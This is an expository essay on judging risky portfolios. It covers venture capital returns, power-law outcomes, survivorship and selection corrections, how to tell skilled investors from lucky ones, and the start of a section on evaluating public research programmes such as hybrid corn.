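The hit rate is a poor measure of this portfolio. It could be 40%, 15% or 5%, depending on whether a hit means getting the stake back, making a profit or making ten times the stake. It also ignores how large the hits are. A cautious investor might get back 1.1 times the stake on 80 of 100 bets and lose the other 20 stakes. That is a hit rate of 80%, but the investor gets back only 88 of the 100 stakes.

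A portfolio with a multiple above 1x can still do worse than the stock market. If the market returns 7% a year, $1 grows to $1.40 in five years and $1.97 in ten. A portfolio that returns 1.45x slightly beats the market if it takes five years, but leaves the investor with about a quarter less than an index fund would have if it takes ten. The public market equivalent measures this by dividing the portfolio's proceeds by those of a similarly timed investment in the stock market. It is 1.03 in the five-year case and 0.74 in the ten-year case. The ratio makes no explicit adjustment for risk, as Hall and Woodward (2007) point out in *The Quantitative Economics of Venture Capital*.

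Fees reduce the return further. Othman (2020), in *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital*, assumed that fund managers take 10% of the capital over the life of a fund and 20% of the profit. On those terms, the managers of our portfolio invest 90 of every 100 stakes they receive and get back 130.5. After the managers take their share of the profit, investors have 1.24 times what they put in.

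These sums work for investments because the returns are in money. Much of the benefit of public research has no market price, so judging that benefit requires other methods.

### What venture investors have earned

Venture capitalists have long said that a third of their investments fail, a third return the money and a third do well. In *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think*, Levine (2014) showed that this rule, which he had used himself, was too optimistic. The investment firm Correlation Ventures collected the results of more than 21,000 financings from 2004 to 2013. Almost two thirds lost money, and only about 4% returned more than ten times the amount invested.

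Correlation later repeated the study, and Levine reported the results in *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven't Changed Much*. Although markets had been strong, almost two thirds of financings still lost money, and fewer than 4% returned 10x or more. The second study covered more than 27,000 investments from 2009 to 2018, according to *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction* (Farina, Arpaia and colleagues, 2023). The two study periods overlap by five years, which partly explains why the results are so similar.

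Horsley Bridge, a firm that invests in venture funds, has data on the investments hundreds of such funds have made since 1985. Dixon (2015) reported in *Performance Data and the 'Babe Ruth' Effect in Venture Capital* that about 6% of those investments produced about 60% of the returns. Similarly, the best five bets in our invented portfolio return 62% of the money.

The Babe Ruth effect in Dixon's title is named after a baseball player who hit many home runs but also struck out a lot. Good funds lost money on a smaller share of their investments than bad funds, but great funds lost money more often than good ones. The great funds made up for these losses with their biggest successes. Their investments that returned more than 10x averaged almost 70x, compared with around 20x at good funds. Ranking the funds by hit rate would therefore put the good ones above the great ones.

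Dixon grouped the funds by their results, so the great funds had the largest winners. His figures show that a fund can make many losing bets and still do very well, but not that taking wilder risks improves its chances. Horsley Bridge also chose which funds to invest in, so the figures may be better than those of venture capital as a whole.

More recent data show a similar pattern, though they measure slightly different things. Othman (2023), in *What Happens to the Typical AngelList SPV Investment?*, studied single-company funds on AngelList, a platform for investing in start-ups. The median investment took about three years to reach 1x and then stayed there. As a rule of thumb, the bottom nine tenths of investments broke even as a group, so all the profit came from the top tenth. The median includes companies that nobody has sold yet, which may be why it looks much better than Correlation's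 figures. Under the valuation policy in Othman's 2020 article, AngelList kept a company that had raised no new money at cost, unless AngelList chose to mark it down.

*Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen, 2026) uses data on 26,522 start-ups founded between 2010 and 2022. The data didn't include valuations, so the paper divides the size of each company's next funding round by the size of its current one, and enters zero if the company raised nothing within three years. Most results were close to 1x or below, and a few reached about 10x. The average was 1.78x, but this isn't a return on investment. A company that raises $20 million after raising $10 million may have sold a larger share of itself without doubling in value, and a profitable company that needs no more money counts as a total loss.

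### How many bets it takes to judge the practice

We can tell whether our portfolio paid off by adding up the returns. Whether making such bets pays off in general is harder to judge, because another 100 bets of the same kind would turn out differently. Suppose the shares in the table are the true probabilities, so that each new bet has a 60% chance of returning nothing, a 1% chance of returning 50x, and so on. The expected multiple is then 1.45x.

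A portfolio of 100 independent bets has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing no 50x winner, and portfolios without one return 0.96x on average. More than a third of the investors who follow this practice will therefore get none of the wins that make it profitable, and many of them will conclude that it doesn't work.

Smaller portfolios usually do worse than the average of all bets. A portfolio of ten returns less than 1.45x about 71% of the time, because a few lucky portfolios raise the average. Similarly, when Othman repeatedly drew ten investments at random from 1,808 on AngelList, an equal stake in all 1,808 beat 66% of the random portfolios before fees.

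An unprofitable practice can also look good. Suppose the chance of a 50x winner is only 0.1% and the other outcomes keep their proportions, so the expected multiple is about 1x. About 10% of investors who make 100 such bets will still have a 50x winner. A portfolio with exactly one 50x winner is about four times as likely under the better practice as under the worse one. A judge who initially thought the two practices equally likely should be about 80% confident, after seeing such a portfolio, that the investor follows the better one.

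Standard errors show how many bets a firmer conclusion would take. The standard deviation of a single bet is about 5.3 stakes, so the average of n independent bets has a standard error of 5.3/√n. With 100 bets this is 0.53, and 1.45x is less than one standard error above 1x. To put it two standard errors above 1x, roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance, requires

2 × 5.3/√n = 0.45

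which gives an n of about 550. Even then, an investor with a true average of 1.45x would pass the test only about half the time, because about half of all samples come out below the true average. Passing it four times in five would take about 1,100 bets. If the money could have earned 1.3x elsewhere, the gap to detect shrinks from 0.45 to 0.15, and the threshold rises from 550 bets to about 5,000.

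### When bets share a cause

These calculations assume that the bets succeed or fail independently, but bets on technology often depend on the same things. Fifty companies developing electric aircraft all need lighter batteries, and almost every start-up finds it easier to raise money in a boom. If any two bets in a portfolio of n have payoffs with correlation r, the average is only as reliable as the average of a smaller number of independent bets:

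effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

With 100 bets and a correlation of 0.05, the effective number is about 17.

| Correlation between bets | 100 bets | 1,000 bets | Limit, however many bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.10 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

The last column is 1/r. If the correlation is above about 0.002, no number of bets can provide as much information as 550 independent ones. Adding a fifty-first aircraft company provides hardly any more information, so a judge needs results from other fields or other decades.

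Shared causes also make a portfolio more likely to have no big winner. Sakamoto, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Venture Capital Portfolio Outliers*, simulated 40 investments that each had a 4% chance of becoming a unicorn, a private company worth at least $1 billion. The expected number of unicorns is 1.6 whether or not the companies' outcomes are correlated. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of getting none is 19.6%. When all 40 companies were in one sector and their outcomes were correlated, the chance rose to 32.4%.

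Spreading the investments across five sectors lowered it only to 29.2%. When Sakamoto and colleagues added the effects of shared locations and types of founder, it went back up to 32.5%. An investor can hold companies in five industries and still depend heavily on one region's economy.

Sakamoto and colleagues had no good data on how private companies move together, so they estimated the links between sectors and regions using share prices from 2020 to 2025 and borrowed the overall strength of the correlation, 0.12, from models of bank loans. Their exact percentages are therefore only illustrative. The 0.12 describes the companies' underlying returns, not whether they become unicorns. In a model like theirs, if two companies each have a 4% chance of becoming a unicorn, a correlation of 0.12 between their returns gives a correlation of about 0.03 between their outcomes. Even this would make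 100 bets equivalent to only 25 independent ones.

### When the average depends on extreme winners

The best possible result in our example is 50x, but real investments can return far more. Othman notes that Peter Thiel made about 2,200 times his money on an early investment in Facebook. Suppose each of our bets also has a 1-in-10,000 chance of returning 2,000x instead of nothing. The expected multiple rises from 1.45x to 1.65x, but the standard deviation rises from 5.3 to about 21. The practice is now more profitable, but telling it apart from one that breaks even takes about 4,000 bets instead of 550.

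Investors who have not yet had a big winner also tend to underestimate this uncertainty. Someone with only the other 99 bets in our portfolio would calculate an average of 0.96x and a standard error of 0.21. Two standard errors above that average is 1.38x, so the investor would wrongly rule out the true figure of 1.45x.

Analysts often describe venture returns with a power law, in which the share of bets that return at least x falls as a fixed power of x. They write the exponent in two ways, which are easy to confuse. Farina and colleagues, who work at the venture firm Moonfire, give the formula for the probability density, in which x has the exponent −α. The share of bets returning at least x is then

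(x/x_min)^−(α − 1)

where x_min is the smallest return. Other writers quote the exponent of this second formula, which is smaller by one. The same data can therefore have an exponent of 2.3 in one article and 1.3 in another. In the density convention, the average is infinite if the exponent is 2 or less, and the variance is infinite if it is 3 or less. In the other convention the limits are 1 and 2.

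Othman estimated an exponent of about 2.3 for the AngelList investments that made money. He wrote that the average is undefined when the exponent is below 2, so he was using the density convention. That convention also fits his data better, since about 1% of the profitable investments returned at least 22x. With a minimum return of 1x, an exponent of 2.3 predicts 1.8% under the density convention and less than 0.1% under the other.

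With a density exponent of 2.3, the average is finite but the variance is infinite. The standard deviation of a sample then tends to keep growing as we add more investments, so there is no fixed number like 5.3 from which to calculate a standard error. The sample average still approaches the true average, but much more slowly than in our example.

Farina and colleagues preferred an exponent of 2.05 and a minimum return of 0.35x. These values fit the common results well, implying that 67% of investments lose money and 3% return at least 10x. But they also imply an average return of 7.35x, two thirds of which comes from the roughly one investment in 4,250 that returns more than 1,000x. If returns were capped at 1,000x, the average would be about 2.6x. Data on ordinary investments can hardly show which average is right.

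A small change in the exponent can also reverse the advice to investors. In Farina and colleagues' simulations with an exponent of 2.05, the chance of losing money fell almost to zero for portfolios of more than 200 investments. With an exponent of 2.3, larger portfolios lost money more often than small ones. In the Kauffman Fellows interview *Venture Returns with Abe Othman of AngelList*, Othman discussed a model in which the earliest investments have an infinite average return. No real company can be worth an unlimited amount, so a judge should treat such a result as a warning that the sample average is unreliable, not as a reason to buy at any price.

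### Losers that left no record

So far we have assumed that the judge knows about every bet. Suppose instead that a database lists the 40 companies in our portfolio that returned something, but only 20 of the 60 that failed. The average return then seems to be 145/60, or about 2.4x. A judge who knows that the investor made 100 bets can calculate the worst case, 1.45x, by assuming that the missing 40 returned nothing.

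A judge who doesn't know how many bets are missing can still calculate how many unrecorded failures would change the verdict. Another 85 would bring the average down to 1x, but only 14 would bring it below the 1.97x that the stock market returned over ten years in the earlier example. A judge who thinks the database could easily have missed 14 failures shouldn't conclude that the investor beat the market.

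A selection correction goes further and estimates the results of the whole population. Cochrane (2005) made the best-known one for venture capital in *The risk and return of venture capital*, using 16,613 financing rounds in 7,765 companies from 1987 to June 2000. By the end of that period, 21% of the investments were in companies that had gone public, 20% in companies that had been acquired, 9% in companies that had gone out of business, and the remaining half in companies that were still private.

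Cochrane could calculate a return for only about 22% of the investments, because many records of flotations and acquisitions were incomplete. The average gain on these was 698%, so investors got back almost eight times their money. If every other investment had returned nothing, the whole group would have returned about 1.7 times the money invested. The S&P 500 index of large American companies was rising so fast that it would have returned as much in a little over three years. Even this worst case depends on accurate records of the largest winners. The database had missed all of Yahoo's funding rounds except the first, which made the return to Yahoo's earliest investors seem larger than it was.

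Cochrane used the timing of the exits to get an estimate instead of a bound. He began with an imaginary case in which every company goes public as soon as its value has grown tenfold. Every observed return is then 10x, whether most companies are thriving or nearly worthless, so the returns show only the level at which companies go public. But if 10% of companies go public in the first year, 10% must have grown at least tenfold in that time. The percentages that go public in later years show how the hidden values spread out.

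In the real data, about 10% of the remaining companies went public or found a buyer each year. Cochrane showed with a simplified calculation why this matters. He used log returns, the natural logarithm of the multiple, which make doubling and halving equal and opposite. If companies exit when their log return reaches 100%, or about 2.7x, several very different populations would produce 10% in the first year:

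| Average log return per year | Standard deviation | Exits by end of year 1 | Exits by end of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78% | 10% | 18% |
| 87% | 10% | 10% | nearly all |
| −64% | 128% | 10% | about 10% |

Only the first resembles the data, in which more than 80% of companies were still private after two years but exits continued steadily. So the typical company must have grown little, while a few did extremely well and others collapsed.

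Another sign of selection is that returns hardly depended on how long investors had waited. Log returns normally build up over time, so five-year log returns should be about five times as large as one-year log returns. In Cochrane's data, log returns averaged 104% for companies that exited after one to two years and 97% for those that took more than five. This would be expected if companies tend to leave the sample when they reach a certain level of success.

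In the full model, a company's value changes at random every three months. Companies with higher values are more likely to exit with a visible return, and those with lower values are more likely to close. Cochrane searched for the combination of growth, volatility and exit chances that made the observed returns and dates most probable. He estimated an average return of 59% a year.

The correction lowered the average annual log return from 72% to 15%. These figures are easier to compare than the often-quoted fall from 698% to 59%, because 698% is the total gain up to the exit and 59% is a gain per year. An investment growing at 59% a year would gain about 698% in roughly four years.

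The average return remains much higher than the average log return because the results vary so much. NBER's *How High are VC Returns?* (2001), a summary of an earlier version of Cochrane's study, gives the example of an investment that is equally likely to double or halve. Its average log return is zero, but its average return is 25%. After ten steps, investors would have 9.3 times their stake on average, but the median investor would just have the original stake.

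Cochrane checked whether the result depended on overvaluing the survivors. When he counted every company still private in June 2000 as worthless, the results were qualitatively similar. Leaving out the data after 1997 also made little difference. But his model assumes that a company's chance of going public depends on its value, not its age, which he called "surely unrealistic" for very short and very long periods. The sample also ends shortly after the peak of the dot-com boom.

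Hall and Woodward used data up to 2003, which included many more of the bad outcomes than Cochrane's data. Their estimate of alpha, the yearly return above what an investment with the same exposure to the stock market should earn, was about 7%, while Cochrane's was 32%. They thought his was too high, perhaps because he assumed that returns follow a lognormal distribution, a bell curve in logarithms. Some of the gap also arises because Cochrane studied the companies' returns before fees, while Hall and Woodward studied what outside investors received after them.

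Korteweg and Sorensen (2011), in *Risk and Return Characteristics of Venture Capital-Backed Entrepreneurial Companies*, estimated each company's value in every month between its funding rounds. A long gap between rounds suggests that the company was doing badly, so their model lowers its estimated value during the gap. They also used the time since the last round to help predict when a new valuation would appear, because companies need fresh money at intervals whether they are doing well or not. Correcting for selection cut estimated alpha by about 40% and raised beta, which measures how strongly an investment moves with the stock market, by about 20%.

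Their average beta was 2.8, compared with 0.6 in Cochrane's most similar estimates and 1.3 in Hall and Woodward's. The choice of beta can reverse the verdict on a portfolio. If the stock market earns 10 percentage points more than a safe investment, a venture portfolio should earn 6 points more than the safe investment with a beta of 0.6, 13 with 1.3 and 28 with 2.8. A portfolio that actually earns 20 points more then has an alpha of +14, +7 or −8 points, respectively.

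The period also matters. Korteweg and Sorensen found moderate alphas before 1995, high ones from 1995 to 2001, and apparently negative ones afterwards. In all three studies, ignoring the hidden losers makes venture capital look much better than it was, but together they don't provide one corrected return that someone judging start-ups today could apply.

### Bets that are still open

Investors often have to judge a portfolio before all its bets have finished. Suppose an investor puts equal stakes in 100 companies. After six years, 50 have closed and returned nothing, 10 have returned 40 stakes in total, and 40 are still private. Valuing the private companies at cost, as AngelList often did, makes the portfolio appear to be worth 0.8 times the money invested. Counting them as worthless, as Knicker and colleagues did with companies that had raised nothing for three years, leaves only the cash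 returned so far, or 0.4 times the money invested.

The worst case is therefore 0.4x. The best case needs an assumption, because a multiple has no upper limit. If the judge thinks the open companies could return at most 3x on average, the range is 0.4x to 1.6x, and the portfolio could still lose or make money. It breaks even if the open companies return 1.5x on average, which the judge can compare with the returns of similar companies of the same age. If the ten companies had returned 110 stakes, the portfolio would have made money even in the worst case.

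Fund managers report cash returned and total value separately. According to Carta's *Q3 2025 VC Fund Performance*, the best funds from 2017 and 2018 are on track to beat the stock market, but most recent funds are well below the 3x total value that many investors see as excellent. These results are provisional because total value includes estimates for companies the funds haven't sold.

Carta, which handles fund administration, also publishes data on how many funds have returned any cash. *Why VC Is So Hard in One Chart Two Reasons* (Walker, 2025) reports that 36% of 2019 funds had done so five years after they started, compared with 72% of 2017 funds at the same age. In mid-2025, the shares were 53% and 85%, according to Carta's *VC Fund Performance*, but this comparison is less fair because the 2017 funds had had two more years to return cash. At the end of 2025, just over half of the 2020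 funds had returned some cash, according to Carta's *Q4 2025 VC Fund Performance*. Most of Carta's funds are small, so large, established funds may differ.

A few companies also account for much of the value on paper. By the end of 2025, the ten largest American unicorns made up 51.8% of the total value of American unicorns, up from 18.5% in 2022, according to PitchBook's *2025 Annual US VC Valuations and Returns Report*. An investor who owns part of one of these ten should report the portfolio's value with and without that company.

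The safest approach is to study bets old enough that nearly all have finished. Cochrane describes a study of one large institution's venture fund investments in which Ljungqvist and Richardson focused on those made before 1992, almost all of which had since produced a final result. Selecting by starting date, like scoring only forecasts whose deadline has passed, avoids favouring outcomes that come sooner, but the results describe the market of an earlier time.

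## Telling a skilled investor from a lucky one

A portfolio can make money even if its owner chose badly. Harris, Jenkinson and colleagues (2023) report in *Has persistence persisted in private equity?* that the average American venture fund started in 1996 returned 6.7 times its investors' money, while the average one started in 1999 returned 0.87 times. Someone who picked start-ups at random in 1996 would probably have beaten a skilled investor who began three years later.

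There are two main ways to look for skill. One is to compare investors with a random benchmark, the results they would have had by picking at random from the same opportunities. The other is to check for persistence, meaning whether investors who did well once do well again.

### Comparing investors with random picks

A random benchmark has to account for the number of investors as well as the state of the market. Suppose 1,000 investors each make ten random bets of the kind in the last section's example, with an expected multiple of 1.45x and a 1% chance of a 50x winner. Each investor has about a 1-in-230 chance of getting two or more 50x winners, so about four of the 1,000 will do so and get back at least ten times their money. The best investor's results are therefore evidence of skill only if they beat what the luckiest of 1,000 random pickers would earn.

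Knicker and colleagues made this comparison for 8,249 investors in 26,522 start-ups, using data from Crunchbase, a database of publicly announced funding rounds. For each deal in an investor's portfolio, they drew a random deal from the same year, industry and region, then averaged the multiples of the drawn deals. They repeated this 1,000 times, so an investor with three health deals from 2015 and one software deal from 2017 was compared with 1,000 random portfolios of the same mix.

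The real portfolios looked much like the random ones. Those that averaged 5x or more were about as common as chance would produce. In about 18% of the real portfolios, no company raised another round, compared with about 20% of the random ones. Investors may therefore have been slightly better than chance at avoiding complete failure, but they showed no skill at finding extreme successes.

Knicker and colleagues also compared each investor with the result that chance would give someone of the same rank. If N investors pick at random, the probability density of the k-th best result being M is proportional to

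S(M)^(k − 1) × ρ(M) × F(M)^(N − k)

Here ρ(M) is the probability density of a single random portfolio's result at M, S(M) is the chance of a result above M, and F(M) is the chance of a result at or below M. In the formula, k − 1 investors finish above M, one at M and the rest below. The top investors tended to earn slightly less than this benchmark, usually by less than two standard deviations.

That shortfall doesn't mean the best investors were worse than chance, because the benchmark for the top ranks could be too high. The formula treats investors as independent, but many of them back the same companies, so they have fewer separate chances of an extreme result. The random draws can also put the same big winner into one portfolio twice, which can't happen to a real investor.

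Other random benchmarks have given similar results. *M6 Investment Challenge* (2024) simulated an investment contest 10,000 times with 163 teams that chose their positions at random, and the results closely matched the real leaderboard. They matched partly because the simulation's mix of positions was chosen to fit the teams' actual returns. Knicker and colleagues randomly reassigned the forecasting errors of 2,810 analysts who predicted company earnings. The most accurate real analysts did slightly worse than the most accurate analysts in the reshuffled data.

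### What a random benchmark can miss

The venture benchmark has the same average as the real portfolios by construction, so it can't show whether venture capitalists as a group choose well. Because it draws only from companies that some investor funded, it wouldn't reveal an ability to spot and reject hopeless companies if every venture capitalist had it. It also doesn't measure skill at choosing the right industry or year, because the random portfolios copy those choices from the real ones.

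The multiples measure growth in the amount raised, not returns, and count a company as zero if it raised nothing for three years. The small advantage at the bottom may therefore mean only that investors preferred companies that would keep raising money. Knicker and colleagues also didn't know how much each investor had put into each company, so someone who invested $20 million in a winner and $1 million in each of nine losers gets the same score as someone who invested $1 million in the winner and $20 million in each loser. They warn that their results don't prove that individual managers lack skill.

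Even with perfect data, a benchmark of this kind could miss a lot of skill. Suppose 800 of 8,000 investors have a 2% chance of finding a 50x winner on each bet, while the rest have a 1% chance. The skilled group's expected multiple is 1.94x instead of 1.45x. If everyone makes ten bets, about 44 investors will have two or more 50x winners. A random benchmark drawn from the same bets would predict about 41, and chance alone often moves that number by six in either direction, so the comparison would not reveal that a tenth of the investors were skilled.

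Checking whether the same people won again would hardly help to tell skill from luck in this example. Of the investors with a 50x winner in their first ten bets, 11.1% would have one in their next ten, compared with 10.4% of the rest. Studies of persistence are more likely to detect skill if they measure something less rare, such as a fund's total return or the share of its companies that go public.

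### Do winners win again?

Kaplan and Schoar (2005), in *Private Equity Performance*, studied 746 funds that had mostly finished. Over three quarters were venture funds, and the rest were buyout funds, which buy established companies. They compared each fund's public market equivalent, a ratio that measures its result against the stock market, with that of the same firm's previous fund. If one venture fund's ratio was 0.10 higher than another's, its firm's next fund had a ratio 0.069 higher, on average, than the other firm's next fund. For buyout funds, the difference was only 0.017.

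When the funds were sorted into thirds by performance, a firm with a fund in the top third had its next fund in the top third 55% of the time and in the bottom third 11% of the time. If luck had decided everything, both figures would have been about 33%.

A firm's successive funds may do equally well simply because they overlap. Funds that a firm started in 1995 and 1998, for example, would both have profited from the dot-com boom. Kaplan and Schoar therefore also compared each fund with the firm's second most recent one before it, typically raised six years earlier, and still found a clear link between their performance.

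Korteweg and Sørensen (2017), in *Skill and Luck in Private Equity Performance*, measured the overlap directly and attributed 44% of the correlation between a firm's funds to it. Even so, firms in the top quarter had expected after-fee returns 7 to 8 percentage points a year higher than those in the bottom quarter.

However, they also found that investors could hardly tell which venture firms were good. Identifying a top-quarter firm with reasonable certainty would take the results of 25 or more past funds. A firm that raises a fund every three years would need about 75 years to build that record. The annual returns of venture funds in Kaplan and Schoar's data had a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points, which helps explain why so many funds are needed. Even the average of 25 independent funds would have a standard error of 6 points, nearly as large as the gap between the best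 and worst firms.

Persistence also doesn't show what the winners are good at. In *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success*, Nanda, Samila and Sorenson (2020) looked at individual investments instead of funds. Their sample had 46,013 investments made between 1961 and 2008, according to IESE Insight. They found that one additional flotation among a venture firm's first ten investments predicted a flotation rate 1.6 percentage points higher among its later investments. One extra flotation in ten is a lead of ten percentage points, so the lead shrank by more than four fifths, but some of it lasted for as many as 50 further investments.

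About half of this persistence came from where, when and at what stage the firms invested. Early success depended largely on being in the right place at the right time, and firms couldn't repeat that on purpose. In the working-paper version, Nanda and colleagues (2018) report that early winners chose no better than anyone else when they moved into industries and regions new to them.

The working paper also tested whether luck alone could start a winning streak. Nanda and colleagues predicted each firm's early success from the results of other firms that invested in the same industry, state, stage and year. This prediction leaves out any talent the firm had for picking particular companies, but it forecast later success as strongly as the firm's actual early success did.

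Nanda and colleagues concluded that early success brings better access to deals. Founders can often choose between investors, and they accept lower valuations from prestigious ones. Other venture firms invite successful firms to invest alongside them. After early wins, firms invested in larger groups and in later rounds, when it is easier to tell which companies will succeed. Adjusting for these changes removed most of the remaining persistence in performance. They quote the venture capitalist Chris Dixon, who estimated that success in venture capital is "probably 10% about picking" and 90% about finding deals and being chosen by founders.

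A firm that got lucky early may therefore be a good investment later, even if it never judged the odds better than its rivals. Its betting would be profitable, but this would not vindicate its first bets.

### Whether persistence has lasted

Most of the funds Kaplan and Schoar studied started before 1995, and their data came from a commercial database that later researchers found to be flawed. Kaplan, Harris and their colleagues repeated the test with better data in the 2023 study. They took the cash flows of 1,408 American venture funds, up to the end of 2020, from the investors' own records. They ranked the funds twice, first by their final or latest results and then by what investors could have known when the firm was raising its next fund.

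| How the previous venture fund was ranked | Next fund in top quarter, after a top-quarter fund | Next fund in top quarter, after a bottom-quarter fund |
|---|---|---|
| Final or latest results, all years | 45% | 10% |
| Results at the time of fundraising, all years | 33% | 18% |
| Results at the time of fundraising, next fund started after 2000 | 30% | 13% |
| If only luck mattered | about 25% | about 25% |

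Judged by final returns, venture firms that did well with one fund have continued to do well with the next. But investors have to decide whether to back the next fund before those returns are known, and a top-quarter record at that point only weakly predicts how it will perform. For buyout funds started after 2000, such a record was no help at all. First-time venture funds from the same period did slightly better on average than funds whose predecessors ranked in the top quarter at the time of fundraising, though the difference was not statistically significant.

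These tables also have a survivorship problem, because they include only firms that raised another fund. They cover 237 venture funds from firms whose previous fund ranked in the top quarter by final results, but only 125 from firms whose previous fund ranked in the bottom quarter. Many firms with poor funds never raised another, so nobody knows how their next funds would have done.

The newest evidence supports the same conclusion. *Chasing Shadows* (Han, Klein and colleagues, 2026) found that final performance is persistent, but that investors who choose managers by interim results may do no better than if they had spread their money equally. Swedroe's *Predicting Outperformance in Private Assets* summarizes an earlier version of the study, which used data from 1985 to 2024 and found strong persistence in venture capital.

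These findings are compatible with the random benchmark. Knicker and colleagues held year, industry and region fixed, which removes much of the persistence that Nanda and colleagues found. They also studied start-ups founded since 2010, while Korteweg and Sørensen found that long-term persistence had already declined in the 2000s, most of all for venture firms. The persistence studies follow the same firm over time and measure actual returns or exits, so they can detect modest differences that a comparison of funding rounds would miss. Better access to deals can't explain the difference in results, because firms with better access should have beaten random picks too.

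### The Babe Ruth effect

Many venture capitalists believe that great investors succeed by taking bigger risks. Their best-known evidence is Dixon's chart, described in the last section, which shows great funds losing money on a larger share of their investments than good funds do. Dixon argues that the best funds "swing hard" and so "either hit big or miss big". On this reading, a fund that rarely loses money is too cautious.

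Horsley Bridge, which supplied the data, also invests in the funds of Dixon's firm, a16z. Evans writes in *In praise of failure* that the sample covers just over 7,000 investments between 1985 and 2014. The chart arranges funds from bad to great results and shows the share of investments that lost money at each level. The line is U-shaped because that share is high for both the worst and the best funds.

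Funds that differ only in how much risk they take, and not at all in skill, would produce the same shape. Suppose there are 1,000 cautious funds and 1,000 risky ones, and each makes 20 equal, independent bets. A cautious bet has a 60% chance of returning 2.5x and otherwise returns nothing. A risky bet has a 5% chance of returning 20x, a 25% chance of returning 2x and a 70% chance of returning nothing. Both kinds have an expected multiple of exactly 1.5x. Sorting the funds by their results gives:

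| Fund's multiple | Cautious funds | Risky funds | Share of bets that lost money |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1x | 21 | 351 | 74% |
| 1x to 2x | 963 | 384 | 48% |
| above 2x | 16 | 265 | 62% |

The great funds lose money more often than the good ones because nearly all of them are risky funds that got lucky. The risky funds that were unlucky are at the bottom of the table. A cautious manager who saw only the last column might decide to take more risks. That would leave the expected multiple at 1.5x but raise the chance of losing money overall from 2% to 35%.

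In Dixon's data, investments that returned more than 10x had a much higher average multiple at great funds than at good ones. This has a similar explanation, since a fund with a 70x winner is likely to rank as great because of that winner, whether its manager was skilled or lucky.

Funds with similar loss rates can have very different returns. Industry Ventures' *Winning by Losing in Early-Stage Investing* (2016) reviewed 20 funds that had invested in more than 500 companies. One fund lost money on 66% of its investments and returned 4.4x, while another lost money on 67% and returned 0.6x. The fund with the lowest loss rate, 14%, returned 1.1x. Industry Ventures concluded that a loss rate between 35% and 70% indicates a healthy balance, but luck could easily have produced this pattern in a sample of only 20 funds. In AVC's *Loss Ratios In Early Stage VC* (2013), the venture capitalist Fred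 Wilson expected about 40% of the investments in his best fund to end up worthless or nearly so, and thought loss rates are a poor guide to performance.

One way to test the two explanations is to look at how a firm's next fund performs. If great funds were merely risky and lucky, their successors should again tend toward very good or very bad results. In the example, a third of the funds that followed a great one would lose money, compared with 19% of all funds. Kaplan and Schoar found the opposite, since only 11% of the funds that followed one in the top third ended up in the bottom third. If the firms behind top funds took more risk, their next funds' results should also have been more widely spread than those of other funds, but Kaplan and Schoar found no increase after adjusting for fund size and starting year.

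So risk and luck probably don't fully explain the success of the great funds, and some firms have an advantage in skill or access. But Kaplan and Schoar had no data on individual investments, so they couldn't tell whether firms with this advantage also lose money more often, or whether the losses help them.

To find out whether taking more risk raises average returns, a researcher would have to classify funds by risk before knowing their results, for example by the age of the companies they planned to back. The sample would have to include every fund that started, not just those that a successful investor had selected. If Dixon is right, the riskier funds should have a higher average return, whereas if the funds differ only in risk, the riskier ones should have the same average and a wider spread. In the example, a difference of 0.2x in the average would be two standard errors from zero with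 about 100 funds of each kind. Real returns vary more than these, so a real test would probably need several hundred.

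## Judging public research programmes and philanthropic grants

Investors can add up their returns in dollars, but a government agency or a foundation usually can't. If an agency pays for research on refrigerator compressors, households gain through lower electricity bills and the agency gets nothing back. The agency itself, or someone who helped run the programme, often estimates what the households saved. Their accounts naturally dwell on the successes, but someone judging the programme can still learn a good deal from them, as long as they include all of the programme's costs.

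### Making the winners pay for the whole programme

A programme passes the lower-bound test if the benefits of a few successes exceed the cost of the entire programme, failures included. Suppose an agency spends $1,000 million on 40 projects, and three of them yield benefits worth $1,800 million. The programme passes, and the judge doesn't need to know what the other 37 achieved, since any benefit from them would only improve the result. Counting only the winners' benefits is harmless here because the cost of every project is still counted. Comparing the $1,800 million with the cost of the three winning projects alone would be a mistake.

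The agency must also have caused the benefits. If half of them would have come anyway, it deserves credit for only $900 million, and the programme fails. The programme passes only if the agency caused at least 56% of the benefits. Failing doesn't prove that the programme lost money, because the other 37 projects may have been worth more than the $100 million shortfall.

Delay can change the result too. If benefits of $1,800 million arrive ten years after the spending, and the money could have earned 7% a year elsewhere, those benefits are worth only about $915 million when the money is spent. The judge should also check that none of the ignored projects did serious harm. Because payoffs are uneven, a programme can pass thanks to one lucky success that the same policy would seldom repeat.

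In *Research Costs and Social Returns* (1958), the economist Zvi Griliches made the best-known early estimate of what research returns to society. He studied hybrid corn, which breeders produce by crossing inbred lines, and counted the research costs of both public experiment stations and private seed companies. He measured the benefit as what the country would lose if hybrid corn disappeared, assuming cautiously that it raised yields by 15% and subtracting the extra cost of the seed. He estimated that by 1955 the research was earning at least 700% a year.

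That figure means that each dollar of past research cost, with interest added up to 1955, was bringing in at least $7 a year, so it is not comparable with an ordinary investment return. Griliches also calculated the internal rate of return, the interest rate at which costs and benefits balance, and got 35% to 40%.

An obvious objection is that Griliches had picked one of the greatest successes in farming. He accepted that his figure described a success, and that a return on research in general would have to include the cost of failed projects, the "dry holes", as oil companies call wells that find nothing. His costs included failed breeding work on hybrid corn, but not failed research in other fields.

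The size of the return answers part of the objection. At an interest rate of 10%, a permanent income of $7 a year is worth $70. Hybrid corn could therefore have paid for itself and for 69 equally expensive programmes that achieved nothing.

Crediting hybrids with the rise in corn yields assumes that corn would not have improved much without them. Monthly Review's *The Political Economy of Hybrid Corn* dismisses economists' claims about the purely social benefits of hybrid corn as myths, and points out that farmers had long improved their crop by selecting the best ears. Farmers have to buy hybrid seed again each year, which gave seed companies a reason to prefer it. If breeders could have raised the yields of ordinary corn by half as much with the same effort, hybrids deserve credit for only half of the gain.

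### Three small projects in a $22 billion programme

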